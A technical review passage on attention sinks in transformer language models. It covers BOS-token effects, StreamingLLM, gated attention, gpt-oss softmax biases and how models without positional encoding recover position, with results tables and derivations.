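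Repeating one word many times can also produce false first tokens later in a text. Yona and colleagues prove that if a fixed beginning precedes $n$ copies of a word, the vector of the last copy approaches that of the word standing alone as $n$ grows. This happens because the beginning gets a shrinking share of the attention, so the last copy's attention output comes almost entirely from copies of the same word. Llama 1 needed about 450 copies, Llama 2 about 1,000 and Llama 3 about 4,000 before the sink neurons responded as they do to BOS. Some words never had this effect in Llama 2, so the theorem doesn't cover everything the neurons respond to.

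### Whether BOS always came first in training

The remaining disagreement is why removing BOS destroys the sink in one RoPE model and leaves it largely intact in another. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-style models with about 120 million parameters, varying how BOS appeared in the training texts and whether tokens could attend across document boundaries. Training texts usually consist of several documents joined together and cut to a fixed length. The table gives the share of heads with a sink at the first token, then the loss.

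| Attention in training | BOS in training | Test with BOS | Test without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across documents | None | 65.1%, loss 2.69 | 65.2%, loss 2.70 |
| Across documents | Always first | 90.8%, loss 2.69 | 0.05%, loss 7.56 |
| Within documents | None | not reported | 28.2%, loss 2.67 |
| Within documents | Before each document | 83.3%, loss 2.67 | 50.2%, loss 2.68 |
| Within documents | Always first | 90.6%, loss 2.67 | 0.0%, loss 7.78 |

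(In the first row, the token that separates documents stands in for BOS.)

Models trained with BOS always in first position relied on it completely, and both the sink and the predictions collapsed without it. This is probably because BOS is easier to learn than the signal from the causal mask, since its embedding is available from the first layer. If BOS is always there in training, the model doesn't need to learn the causal-mask signal as well. Models trained with other first tokens some of the time learned to use those too.

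The row with BOS before each document shows how a model can learn to use both position and token. Because the joined documents are cut to a fixed length, some training texts start mid-document, with an ordinary word. The trained model has a strong sink when BOS is present and a weaker one when it is absent, and its loss is nearly the same in both cases. Barbero and colleagues cite the Llama 3 report for the practice of limiting attention to one document, so this row may be the closest to Llama 3's training. Qwen corresponds to the rows without BOS.

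Mistral-7B-v0.3's attention looks like that of a model that always saw BOS first, but its loss does not. Peng and colleagues measured a loss of 2.44 with BOS and 2.39 without it, whereas the small models' loss nearly tripled without BOS. Text length might explain this, since they used at most 64 tokens and Barbero and colleagues used at least 512. Mistral might also form a sink on some other token, which would not show up in a count at position 0.

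Peng and colleagues instead argue that Mistral never learned a positional sink because of sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Later tokens in long training texts therefore cannot attend to BOS. However, Mistral AI dropped the sliding window from its 7B model after version 0.1. Yona and colleagues found that repeated ordinary words activate the same sink neurons as BOS even in version 0.1, which we would not expect if the window prevented a positional sink.

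BOS also affects how quickly the sink forms. Peng and colleagues trained models with over a billion parameters. After 20 billion tokens, 36% of heads had a sink in the model trained with BOS and 10% in the one trained without it. After 100 billion tokens, 77% and 80% did. They suggest that a varying first word slows sink formation because the model also has to use that word to predict the second one, while the best prediction after BOS is always the same.

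Two further training experiments separate the effect of a constant token from that of the first position. In *Attention Needs to Focus*, a fixed token placed second in every training text became the sink in place of the first token, but the first token was the sink again when the fixed token was about 16 tokens from the start. A constant token seems to be a good sink only if nearly all other tokens can attend to it. Gu and colleagues let the first five tokens of each training text attend to one another. Sinks then appeared among all five and not only on the first, as one would expect if the causal mask gives position 0 its special status.

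### Absolute position in the attention weights

The first token is an extreme case of a wider effect, since attention in RoPE models also depends on absolute position elsewhere in the text. To measure this leakage, Ruscio and colleagues sampled 4,000 pairs of positions for each head and fitted two regressions to the scores:

$$s_{ij} = f(i-j) + \varepsilon, \qquad s_{ij} = f(i-j) + \beta i + \gamma j + \varepsilon$$

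The function $f$ has one free value for every offset, so the first regression captures anything that depends on offset alone. The leakage is the extra share of variance that the second one explains:

$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{offset only}}$$

For a given offset, $i$ and $j$ rise together, so the second regression adds only one slope. It can detect a steady trend along each diagonal of the attention grid, but it is badly suited to detecting a sink, which affects a single column.

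Ruscio and colleagues trace the leakage to two sources. One is the softmax. Even if every score depends only on offset, the weight is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{\sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)}}$$

and the denominator has more terms for later tokens. The other source is the residual stream, which can carry information about position into the queries and keys.

To separate leakage through the causal mask from leakage through the residual stream, they removed the mask from the trained models, so that the softmax denominator had the same number of terms at every position. They attribute the leakage that remained to the residual stream and the leakage that disappeared to the mask.

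| Model | $\Delta R^2$ with the mask | Without the mask | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 12% |

The averages are small because the leakage is concentrated at the start of the text. In Llama it is 0.296 for the first five attending tokens and 0.003 after position 200. This fits the softmax explanation, since adding one term changes a short sum more than a long one.

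The exact split is much less certain. It rests on the assumptions that the two parts are additive and that removing the mask doesn't change the residual stream's contribution. But without the mask, position 0 can attend to the whole text, and the closed path no longer exists. Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that the split is approximate. As an indirect check, they disabled RoPE in two ways and expected similar increases in leakage. Leakage rose by factors of 2.9 and 2.7 in Llama but 3.2 and 2.4 in Qwen.

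The published numbers are also inconsistent. Ruscio and colleagues define the leakage on the scores, which the model computes before the softmax. In layer 0 these scores are the same with and without the mask, so all of that layer's leakage should remain without the mask. They report that only about half remains in Mistral, which suggests that they fitted the attention weights instead. They also report that 50% to 90% remains in individual Mistral layers, with an average of 66%, which rules out an overall share of 12%. The results support the claim that both sources exist, but not the percentages.

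One experiment connects the leakage to BOS. In Llama-3.2-3B without the mask, replacing the BOS embedding with a random token's lowered the leakage for the first five tokens by about 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068. Ruscio and colleagues attribute this drop to the closed path, although position 0 was not on a closed path in that experiment. Repeating it with the mask in place would be a better test. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the 52 heads with the strongest sinks lowered the average leakage by 8%, while switching off 52 random heads lowered it by 17%, so the sink heads don't seem to be the leakage's main source.

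### Sinks as reference points

In an earlier paper, *What are you sinking?*, the same three researchers (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) argue more broadly that tokens need fixed reference points to relate their vectors to one another, and that sinks supply these points. They distinguish three arrangements of sinks and attribute the number and place of the sinks mainly to the positional encoding.

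Models with standard RoPE, such as Llama 3 and Gemma, have one reference point, BOS, which gets 30% to 40% of the attention. Qwen2.5 and Phi-2, which reportedly use slower rotations, have several reference points that each get 10% to 15%. In encoders with absolute positional embeddings, such as BERT, attention shifts from the first token to the last as the layers get deeper.

Their explanation for RoPE is that the token at position 0 has a computational advantage because it is the only one the encoding doesn't rotate. This can't be right, because attention scores depend only on the difference between two rotations. Numbering the positions from 1,000 would rotate the first token too and leave the sink exactly as it was. The argument about slower rotations has a similar problem, because Llama 3 also slows most of its rotations, by using a larger base, yet is one of their examples of a single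 reference point.

The models they compare differ in much more than their positional encoding. BERT has no causal mask, and special tokens mark both ends of its input. GPT-2 combines absolute embeddings with a causal mask and has a single sink on the first token, so absolute embeddings alone don't produce two reference points. In Barbero and colleagues' experiments, changing the placement of BOS in training moved the share of heads with a sink from 28% to 91%, even though the encoding stayed the same.

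Qwen2.5 also fits its category poorly. In 2026, Ruscio and colleagues found heads in Qwen2.5-3B that give practically all their attention to position 0. Because these are the strongest heads, the average over all heads could still be spread across several tokens, but a model with such heads does have a dominant sink.

It is harder to assess whether sinks work as reference points at all. Ruscio and colleagues give the example "The cat chased the mouse", in which they say BOS provides a path for comparing "mouse" with "cat". But BOS can't attend to "cat", and its vector is the same in every text, so it can't pass on anything about "cat". Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than those of other tokens, so a head that attends to that token adds little to the residual stream.

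A weaker version of the idea is still possible, in which the sink helps determine how much a head reads from the text but does not serve as the origin of a coordinate system. The match between a query and BOS's constant key would give each head a fixed standard, and other tokens would get attention only to the extent that their scores approach or exceed it. One could test the stronger version by rotating BOS's value vectors while leaving its keys unchanged, then checking whether later layers still compare words correctly.

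## Models deprived of their sink: StreamingLLM, gated attention and gpt-oss

If tokens need the sink as a fixed reference point, a model without one should do worse at tasks that depend on where things are in a text. Some researchers removed the sink by deleting the first tokens from a trained model's memory, which ruined its predictions. Others trained models whose heads can add nothing to the residual stream even if they don't attend to a sink. When researchers compared such models with ordinary ones, the new models usually paid far less attention to the first token, and their predictions were about as good or better.

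### Deleting the first tokens

When a model generates text, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, and an obvious way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that this fails as soon as the first tokens are dropped. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when its cache held the 1,024 most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent. Xiao and colleagues named the second method StreamingLLM.

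The softmax explains much of the damage. If the first token had the weight $a_{i1}$, removing it changes every other weight to

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{i1}}$$

Once the sink is removed, a head that gave it 95% of its attention gives each remaining token 20 times as much as before. The head used to add almost nothing because the sink's value vectors are short. Now it adds a full-strength mixture of the remaining tokens' value vectors, an input that later layers rarely received in training.

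Models vary considerably in how much worse they perform without the first tokens, and in how many of those tokens must be restored. The table gives each model's perplexity on 100 books, with a cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama 2 and 2,048 for the others.

| Model | No first tokens kept | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| MPT 7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
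| Pythia 12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models generally spread their sink over the first several tokens because their training texts didn't all start with the same token. But in this table, only Llama 2 needs more than one initial token.

### Cache positions and line breaks

StreamingLLM numbers tokens by their place in the cache. Suppose the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8, and the model is processing token 9. These eight tokens get positions 0 to 7. In a RoPE model, StreamingLLM stores the keys before rotation and rotates them at every step. Once the cache is full, the sink stays at the same distance from the current token however long the text becomes, so no offset exceeds the cache size. With this numbering, perplexity stayed stable over more than four million tokens.

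Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks to test whether the original words mattered. Perplexity rose only from 5.40 to 5.60, so the words contributed very little. However, line breaks may be unusually good substitutes. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) note in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* that delimiters can also act as sinks in Llama 2, so four random words would have been a stricter test.

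Xiao and colleagues take the result as evidence that the absolute position of the first tokens matters more than their meaning. But being first in the cache isn't enough, since the model still fails with a plain sliding window, where the oldest remaining token comes first. Unlike the text's original first token, that token had other tokens before it when the model computed its keys and values.

Another baseline in the StreamingLLM paper supports this explanation. It recomputes all keys and values in the window for every new token, which is slow but gives about the same perplexity as StreamingLLM. The oldest token in the window then has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it presumably becomes a new sink.

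StreamingLLM keeps a model working on long streams but doesn't extend its memory, because the model can't attend to text that has left the cache. Xiao and colleagues gave the chat version of Llama 2 70B science questions in one continuous stream. With StreamingLLM, it answered 91.37% of the easier set correctly, compared with 91.29% when it got each question separately. With a plain sliding window, it answered 0.12% correctly.

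### A head with nothing to do

Xiao and colleagues suggest that heads use the sink to get rid of attention they don't need, since the attention weights must sum to one. Guo and colleagues developed this idea using a task in which it is clear exactly when a head is needed. They generated sequences of characters from the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, except that after any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character copied the one *before* the trigger.

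In a transformer with one layer and one head, the head learned to attend to the previous token and copy it at trigger characters. At all other characters it attended to BOS, whose value vector was close to zero, and the feed-forward layer made the prediction. Removing the head's output did not affect these predictions but made the copying worse than random guessing. The same head acts as a previous-token head in one state and a sink head in the other, and Guo and colleagues call these states active and dormant.

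They found a similar head in Llama 2 7B, head 25 of layer 16 (both counted from zero). It attends to the first token on Wikipedia text and to other tokens on code. Setting its output to zero clearly raised the loss on code and barely changed it on Wikipedia. This is good evidence that the head does little when it attends to the sink. However, they chose this head because its two states were easy to interpret, and it may be less clear what makes other heads switch between states.

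The account also explains why the sink keeps growing after a model has learned its task. Let $\alpha$ be the sink's attention score at an ordinary token, with all other scores at zero. If the sink's value vector contributes nothing to the prediction, the remaining error comes from the attention that still goes to other tokens, and late in training

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \propto e^{-2\alpha} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log t$$

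The ratio of the sink's weight to any other token's weight is $e^{\alpha}$, so it grows with the square root of training time. As the sink gets more attention, any content in its value vector does more harm, so training shrinks that vector. A smaller value vector makes the sink a better place for unneeded attention. In OLMo 7B, Guo and colleagues saw the sink's score rise roughly logarithmically between training steps 10,000 and 100,000 while its value vectors shrank.

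Their theory also allows a head to give BOS only a moderate weight, if BOS's value vector exactly cancels the other tokens' contributions. The proof assumes that each character occurs a fixed number of times. In real text these counts vary, so one fixed vector can't always cancel the contributions, which probably favours a strong sink with a value vector close to zero.

### Less mixing between tokens

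In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect the model from over-mixing. Every head that averages over many tokens makes their vectors more alike, and over many layers the differences between tokens could disappear. Attention to a first token that adds almost nothing to the head's output slows this down.

Attention can make token vectors more or less similar, depending on what the head writes. Suppose two tokens have vectors at right angles. The first token can attend only to itself, and the second attends equally to both. If the head copies what it reads and adds it to each token's vector, the cosine similarity of the two vectors rises from 0 to 0.32. If the head instead subtracts half of what it reads, the similarity falls to −0.32, even though the attention pattern is the same.

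Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, turned this into a checkable condition for trained models. They compared attention in which each token attends only to itself with attention spread evenly over all earlier tokens, and derived when moving from one to the other makes tokens more similar. This depends on what the value and output matrices do to the differences between tokens.

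In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral 7B, more even attention made token representations more similar in most heads. This supports Barbero and colleagues' premise that dense attention smooths out differences between tokens. It doesn't show that a sink is necessary to prevent this, because each token attending to itself prevents mixing just as well. The theory also covers only one attention step at a time and leaves out the feed-forward layers, which could restore some of the differences.

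The do-nothing and over-mixing accounts are compatible, since a head that adds nothing also mixes nothing. But the over-mixing account only requires that an idle head bring in no information from other tokens, while the do-nothing account also requires its output to be zero.

### A task that requires a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that for one kind of task, every accurate softmax model must have a sink. Each sequence starts with BOS, which has no content, followed by tokens with random content, one of which is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except BOS. Everywhere else, it must output zero.

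For a model with a single attention layer, let $V$ be the combined value and output matrix. At an ordinary token $i$, the task requires

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, V x_j \approx 0$$

Because the content is random, the terms can't reliably cancel, so each has to be small. Either the weight $a_{ij}$ is close to zero or $V$ erases the content of token $j$. But $V$ can't erase it, because the average at the trigger depends on the same content. The head must therefore put almost no weight on any token with content, including the current one, which leaves only BOS. As the error goes to zero, the weight on BOS approaches one at every ordinary token.

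In a model with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some ordinary token. The trained models were consistent with this. With sequences of 16 tokens, a single softmax head put nearly all its attention on BOS at positions other than the trigger, while a model with four layers of four heads had at least one head without a sink. When Ran-Milo replaced softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one, the models solved the task with almost no attention on BOS.

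The theorem is about a token without content, which needn't be the first token. In this task BOS has its own marker and the model has no positional encoding, so the proof is no evidence that heads need a landmark in the text. Gemma 7B's apostrophe head behaves much like the model in the theorem, but a real model can tolerate a small output where the theorem requires practically none.

Súkeník and colleagues also object that the proof moves a pair of tokens from anywhere in the text to positions 2 and 3 and assumes their vectors stay the same. In a model with absolute positional embeddings, a word at position 300 has a different vector from the same word at position 2. Their own theorem accounts for positional embeddings. It states that, under conditions they checked in trained models, a head outputs zero at some tokens exactly when it has a sink there.

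### Heads that attend to the current token

An idle head can attend to the current token instead of a sink if it is allowed to change that token using only the token's own information. This produces a bright line on the diagonal of the attention grid. The head then behaves like a small feed-forward layer, because its output depends on one token alone. Súkeník and colleagues find that such diagonal patterns are common in trained transformers. Head 5 in the first layer of Gemma 7B is one example.

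Sinks are still more common, which Súkeník and colleagues attribute to the size of the weights required. They prove that in a wide range of conditions a head needs smaller weights to attend to a sink than to attend to the current token, and training usually penalises large weights.

The geometry of the token vectors may explain this. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, they found that BOS never had a positive cosine similarity with any other token, while ordinary tokens tend to resemble one another. Suppose all vectors have length one, and ordinary tokens have a similarity of 0.5 to each other and −0.5 to BOS. A head that scores tokens by similarity times $c$ gives the current token $c$ and the other ordinary tokens $0.5c$, a gap of $0.5c$. If the head reverses the sign, BOS scores $0.5c$ and other ordinary tokens $-0.5c$, a gap of $c$. Weights of the same size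 therefore make a much sharper sink than a diagonal. A diagonal head also has to distinguish every token from every other, while a sink head only has to recognise BOS.

### Attention that need not sum to one

If heads use sinks because their weights must sum to one, relaxing that rule should remove the sink. Gu and colleagues' sigmoid attention relaxes it, and their further comparison in smaller models shows that the sum is what matters. With softmax attention, 18.18% of heads had a sink and the loss was 3.73. With independent sigmoid weights, 0.44% of heads had one and the loss was 3.70. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, sinks returned in 30.24% of heads and the loss was 3.74. The small differences in loss suggest that sinks neither helped nor hurt these models much.

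A team led by Alibaba's Qwen researchers kept the softmax and put a gate after it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply what a head has read by numbers between zero and one, which the model computes from the current token:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O\Big(\sigma(W_G x_i) \odot \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j\Big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A head can now close its gate and add nothing, wherever its attention goes. Qiu and colleagues tested many variants in models with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

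| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| One number per coordinate | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| On the values, before averaging | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| The same for every token | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Never below one half | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

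The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate that depends on the attending token and can close almost completely. A head needs these properties to switch itself off at some tokens and not at others, so the pattern supports the do-nothing account well. Gating the values also removed most of the massive activations but left much of the sink.

The better predictions have less to do with losing the sink. The shared gate gave 85% of the improvement in perplexity while the first token still got 30% of the attention, and the gate whose value could not fall below one half gave nearly half the improvement with the sink almost intact. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate's non-linearity, which lets a head compute more than the product of its value and output matrices. Extra parameters aren't the main reason, since one gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters.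 Adding 201 million to the ordinary model lowered its perplexity only to 5.953.

### The learned term in gpt-oss

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have learned biases in the softmax, as *Attention Needs to Focus* describes. Such a bias $b$ adds a term to the denominator that belongs to no token:

$$\tilde a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{\ell \le i} e^{s_{i\ell}}}$$

The weights on the text now sum to less than one, and the rest goes nowhere. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying the ordinary weights by a gate. Writing $Z_i$ for the ordinary denominator, we get

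$$\tilde a_{ij} = a_{ij} \cdot \frac{Z_i}{Z_i + e^{b}} = a_{ij}\,\sigma(\log Z_i - b)$$

Suppose a head attends over 100 tokens that all score zero, and $b = \log 100 \approx 4.6$. The gate is then at 50%. If one token scores 10 instead, the gate opens to 99.5%, so the head writes at nearly full strength when there is a match. But with 10,000 tokens that all score zero, the gate opens to 99% even though none of them matches. A sink on the first token has the same weakness, because its score stays fixed as the number of competing tokens grows. The gate in Qiu and colleagues' models avoids this problem because it depends only on the current token's vector.

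Xiao and colleagues had tested the simplest case, $b = 0$, which adds 1 to the denominator. They trained three models with 160 million parameters and measured perplexity with a cache of 1,024 tokens. Keeping only the empty slot and the recent tokens apparently gave a perplexity of 19.90. Perplexity fell to 18.01 only when the cache also kept some of the first tokens, possibly because the slot's score is fixed at zero. To give the slot half the attention among 1,024 tokens, a head must lower all the other scores to about −7, which a learned $b$ makes unnecessary.

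The third model was trained with a learned token at the start of every text. Its perplexity was 18.01 with only that token and the recent ones in the cache, but 1,235 without the learned token. The ordinary model's perplexity rose only to 27.87 without its first tokens. The learned token did not hurt performance on seven standard benchmarks.

The effect of gpt-oss's learned term is much harder to determine. Measuring how it changes first-token attention and quality would require an otherwise identical model without the term, and the released models' benchmark scores can't replace that comparison. Sun and colleagues' GPT-2 with an extra learned key makes it plausible that the term draws attention away from the first token without harming the model, but their extra key also had a value, which gpt-oss's term lacks.

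### Finding things without a sink

Qiu and colleagues' long-text results come closest to testing whether a model needs its sink to handle position. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, with and without gates, on 3.5 trillion tokens, and then on longer texts of 32,000 tokens. They then extended the models' context to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which changes the rotary frequencies. The table gives scores on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks such as finding facts hidden in a long text.

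| Length of text | Ordinary | Gated | Ordinary, after YaRN | Gated, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 16,000 | 83.15 | 84.61 | 61.23 | 76.74 |
| 32,000 | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 | not reported | not reported | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 | not reported | not reported | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Within the training length, the model without a sink performed no worse. After the change in frequencies, the model with a sink did much worse than the one without, the opposite of what we would expect if the sink gave tokens a stable point of reference. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ordinary models use the sink to regulate their attention and that this balance fails when the rotations change. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B shows how that could happen, since its preference for BOS comes largely from one slow rotary pair. Qiu and colleagues didn't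 test their explanation, and the gate may help for other reasons.

StreamingLLM also provides evidence against the sink being a positional anchor. Once the cache is full, each new token pushes out an old one, and the remaining recent tokens move one place closer to the sink. If the model measured position from the sink, those tokens' positions would change at every step, yet perplexity stays stable. But perplexity depends heavily on nearby words, so it could stay stable even if the model lost track of long-range positions.

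A September 2026 comparison, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, measures sink strength and the effect of position separately. It measures the effect of position as the share of facts a model recalls from the last quarter of a text minus the share it recalls from the first quarter. Sink strength and this gap varied independently across four architectures, which again suggests that they are different problems.

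Despite its title, the comparison used models with about a million parameters, and the gate didn't reproduce the fall in first-token attention that Qiu and colleagues found. The million-token tests have been planned but not run, though their pass criteria are already fixed. They are meant for Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that combines gates with layers that have no softmax. Its developers published benchmark scores but no measurements of its attention sink.

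These results don't rule out a small positional role for the sink. The gated model still gave the first token 4.8% of its attention on average, which would be enough for one head in twenty to keep a complete sink. RULER mostly tests whether a model can find text by its content, which a model could do well even if it counted positions poorly. One could train gated and ordinary models on Urrutia and colleagues' number task, in which the model must go back a given number of tokens, and compare how sharply their previous-token heads attend. If the sink is an anchor, the gated model should do worse in this comparison even when the two models are equally good at retrieval.

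## Models trained with little or no positional encoding

A model with no positional encoding (NoPE) has neither position vectors nor rotations, so any previous-token head in it can get positional information only from the causal mask. Haviv and colleagues showed in 2022 that a large NoPE model predicts text almost as well as one with learned position vectors. A single head can't pick out the previous token from the mask alone, but in theory several layers together can.

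### Why one head is not enough

Barbero and colleagues prove the limit on a single head with a text of three tokens, BOS followed by the same word $x$ twice. In the first layer of a NoPE model, the residual stream contains only word embeddings, so both copies of $x$ have the same key. The third token therefore gives both copies the same score $s$, and its weight on the previous token is

$$a_{32} = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s_{31}} + 2e^{s}} = \frac{1}{e^{s_{31}-s} + 2} < \frac{1}{2}$$

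The third token gives the previous token less than half of its attention, whatever the values of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Barbero and colleagues require a previous-token head to be able to bring this weight arbitrarily close to one, so no NoPE head qualifies. The third token gives itself the same weight, so no NoPE head can always attend to the current token either.

A first-layer NoPE head also fails to track the previous token in text without repeated words, whereas GPT-2's early previous-token heads falter on repeated words but still work on most text. In "red blue green" and "blue red green", each after a BOS token, each word's score at "green" is the same in both texts, so "red" and "blue" keep their attention weights when they swap places. These two weights sum to less than one, so at least one of the words gets less than half of the attention, and that word is the previous token in one of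 the two texts.

The limit is stricter for random tokens because every order of the earlier tokens is equally likely. The average weight on the previous token then can't exceed an equal share of the attention, which is about 1% for the 100th token.

The proof by Barbero and colleagues covers a single head, and they make no claim about several heads in sequence. It requires the two copies of $x$ to have the same residual stream. From the second layer onwards their residual streams may differ, because the first copy has averaged over BOS and one $x$, and the second over BOS and two. Barbero and colleagues still find the single-head case informative, because Gemma 7B has a previous-token head in its first layer, where a NoPE model could not have one.

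This workaround depends on the BOS token. Without it, in a text made up only of copies of $x$, all the residual streams stay equal, as they do in Llama. Gu and colleagues prove that every head in every layer of a NoPE model then gives each of the $i$ available tokens a weight of exactly $1/i$. Even a very deep NoPE model therefore can't single out the previous token in such a text, whereas a RoPE head can, because its rotations still depend on the offset.

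### Position from a running average

Suppose a first-layer head gives every token a score of zero. It then spreads its attention evenly, so the token at position $i$ gives BOS a weight of $1/i$. If the head's value is one for BOS and zero for all other tokens, it writes $1/i$ into the residual stream, and later layers can compute the position from it. GPT-2 small has similar heads, whose attention to BOS changes smoothly along the text.

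The signal weakens quickly, because the values at neighbouring positions differ by only

$$\frac{1}{i-1} - \frac{1}{i} = \frac{1}{i(i-1)}$$

Neighbouring values of $1/i$ differ by about 0.011 at position 10 and one millionth at position 1,000. Such small differences are a practical problem because computers store numbers with limited precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring values start to round to the same number after about position 180.

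Kazemnejad and colleagues proved in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) that a NoPE transformer can in principle recover absolute position through the causal mask. Barbero and colleagues point out that the proof relies on the universal approximation theorem, which they consider a practical limitation. The theorem guarantees that a large enough feed-forward layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, but not that a layer of ordinary size is large enough or that training will find the right weights.

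Averaging evenly over tokens also leaves two signals that don't need a BOS token. One is the length of the average, which also falls with position in Llama's first layer. If the value vectors of different tokens are independent and have mean zero, the variance of the average falls as $1/i$ and its typical length as $1/\sqrt{i}$. A later layer could estimate the position from this length, but only roughly. In a head with 64 coordinates, chance changes the squared length by about 18%, so a token at position 1,000 could easily look like one at position 850 or 1,200.

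The other signal is that tokens close to each other have similar averages, since they average over nearly the same words. For $j \le i$, the expected cosine similarity is about

$$\cos(\bar v_i, \bar v_j) \approx \sqrt{\frac{j}{i}}$$

where $\bar v_i$ is the average at position $i$. The current token is the most similar to itself, followed by the previous token, and the similarity then declines with distance. A second-layer head that matches these vectors will favour recent tokens. If it also lowers the current token's score, as GPT-2's early heads do, the previous token comes out on top.

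This method depends on normalization, which rescales the vectors to a similar length. Without it, the averages at early positions share fewer tokens with the current average but are also longer vectors, and the two effects cancel exactly in the expected dot product. With normalization, the dot product favours nearby tokens.

The table compares how well each signal separates adjacent positions, taking a single value vector to have length one.

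| Position | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in BOS weight from the previous position | 0.011 | 0.00010 | 0.0000010 |
| Change in typical length from the previous position | 0.017 | 0.00050 | 0.000016 |
| Similarity to the previous token minus similarity to the one before it | 0.054 | 0.0050 | 0.00050 |

Similarity fades most slowly, but a head at position 1,000 would still have to multiply it by 10,000 to score the previous token 5 higher than the token before it. In Gemma 7B's previous-token head, the query and key norms limit scores to about 50 to 100. Late in a text, similarity can therefore make a head attend more to recent tokens than to distant ones, but it can't produce a sharp previous-token pattern without further processing.

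### An induction head in three layers

The usual induction circuit needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer than the induction head. A NoPE model can't have a previous-token head in its first layer, so the circuit needs at least one more layer than in a model with position vectors or RoPE. In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato (2025) state that a three-layer transformer without positional encoding can implement an induction head.

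One way to build such a model starts from the BOS weight. In the first layer, an evenly attending head writes $1/i$ at each position, and the feed-forward layer turns this into two numbers, $i$ and $i^2$. In the second layer, a head uses them to form the query $(2c(i-1),\, -c)$ and the key $(j,\, j^2)$, where $c$ sets how sharply it attends. The score is then

$$s_{ij} = 2c(i-1)j - cj^2 = c(i-1)^2 - c\,(j-i+1)^2$$

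The term $c(i-1)^2$ is the same for every attended token, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining term is zero at the previous token and $-c$ at the tokens on either side. With $c = 5$, the previous token gets about 98.7% of the attention. The head copies that token's identity into the current token's residual stream, and an induction head in the third layer can match against the copy as usual.

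The construction works only if the model computes positions accurately. An error that shifts neighbouring positions equally is harmless, because the query and key shift together. But if the errors at two neighbouring positions differ by half a position, the previous token gets the same attention score as one of its neighbours. Half a position corresponds to an error in $1/i$ of about 0.005 at position 10 but only about 0.0000005 at position 1,000, so a head of this kind should attend sharply to the previous token early in a text and less sharply later.

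Wang and Sato find a different weakness at late positions in two-layer models with absolute position vectors. They calculate what the first layer's key matrix learns in one step of gradient descent, and find that the link between position $i$ and the one before it contains a factor of $1/i$. With a simplified relative encoding, which adds a separate vector for each offset to the keys, the link is equally strong at all positions. The weakening in the absolute model comes from how the head learns, so more precise arithmetic wouldn't remove it.

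Three layers are sufficient for induction in a NoPE model, but two may support a weak form of it. In Muşat and colleagues' model, small differences between running averages let the second layer start matching before a previous-token head had formed. A two-layer NoPE model could use the same differences, though they shrink as the text gets longer.

### A bias towards the start

Researchers disagree about whether trained NoPE models compute position in any of these ways. Haviv and colleagues trained a classifier that could predict the absolute position from the middle layers of their model, and Kazemnejad and colleagues suggested that NoPE models use the mask to simulate an absolute or relative encoding. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reject that suggestion in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, arguing that the mask biases a model towards the start of the text but does not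 give it general information about position.

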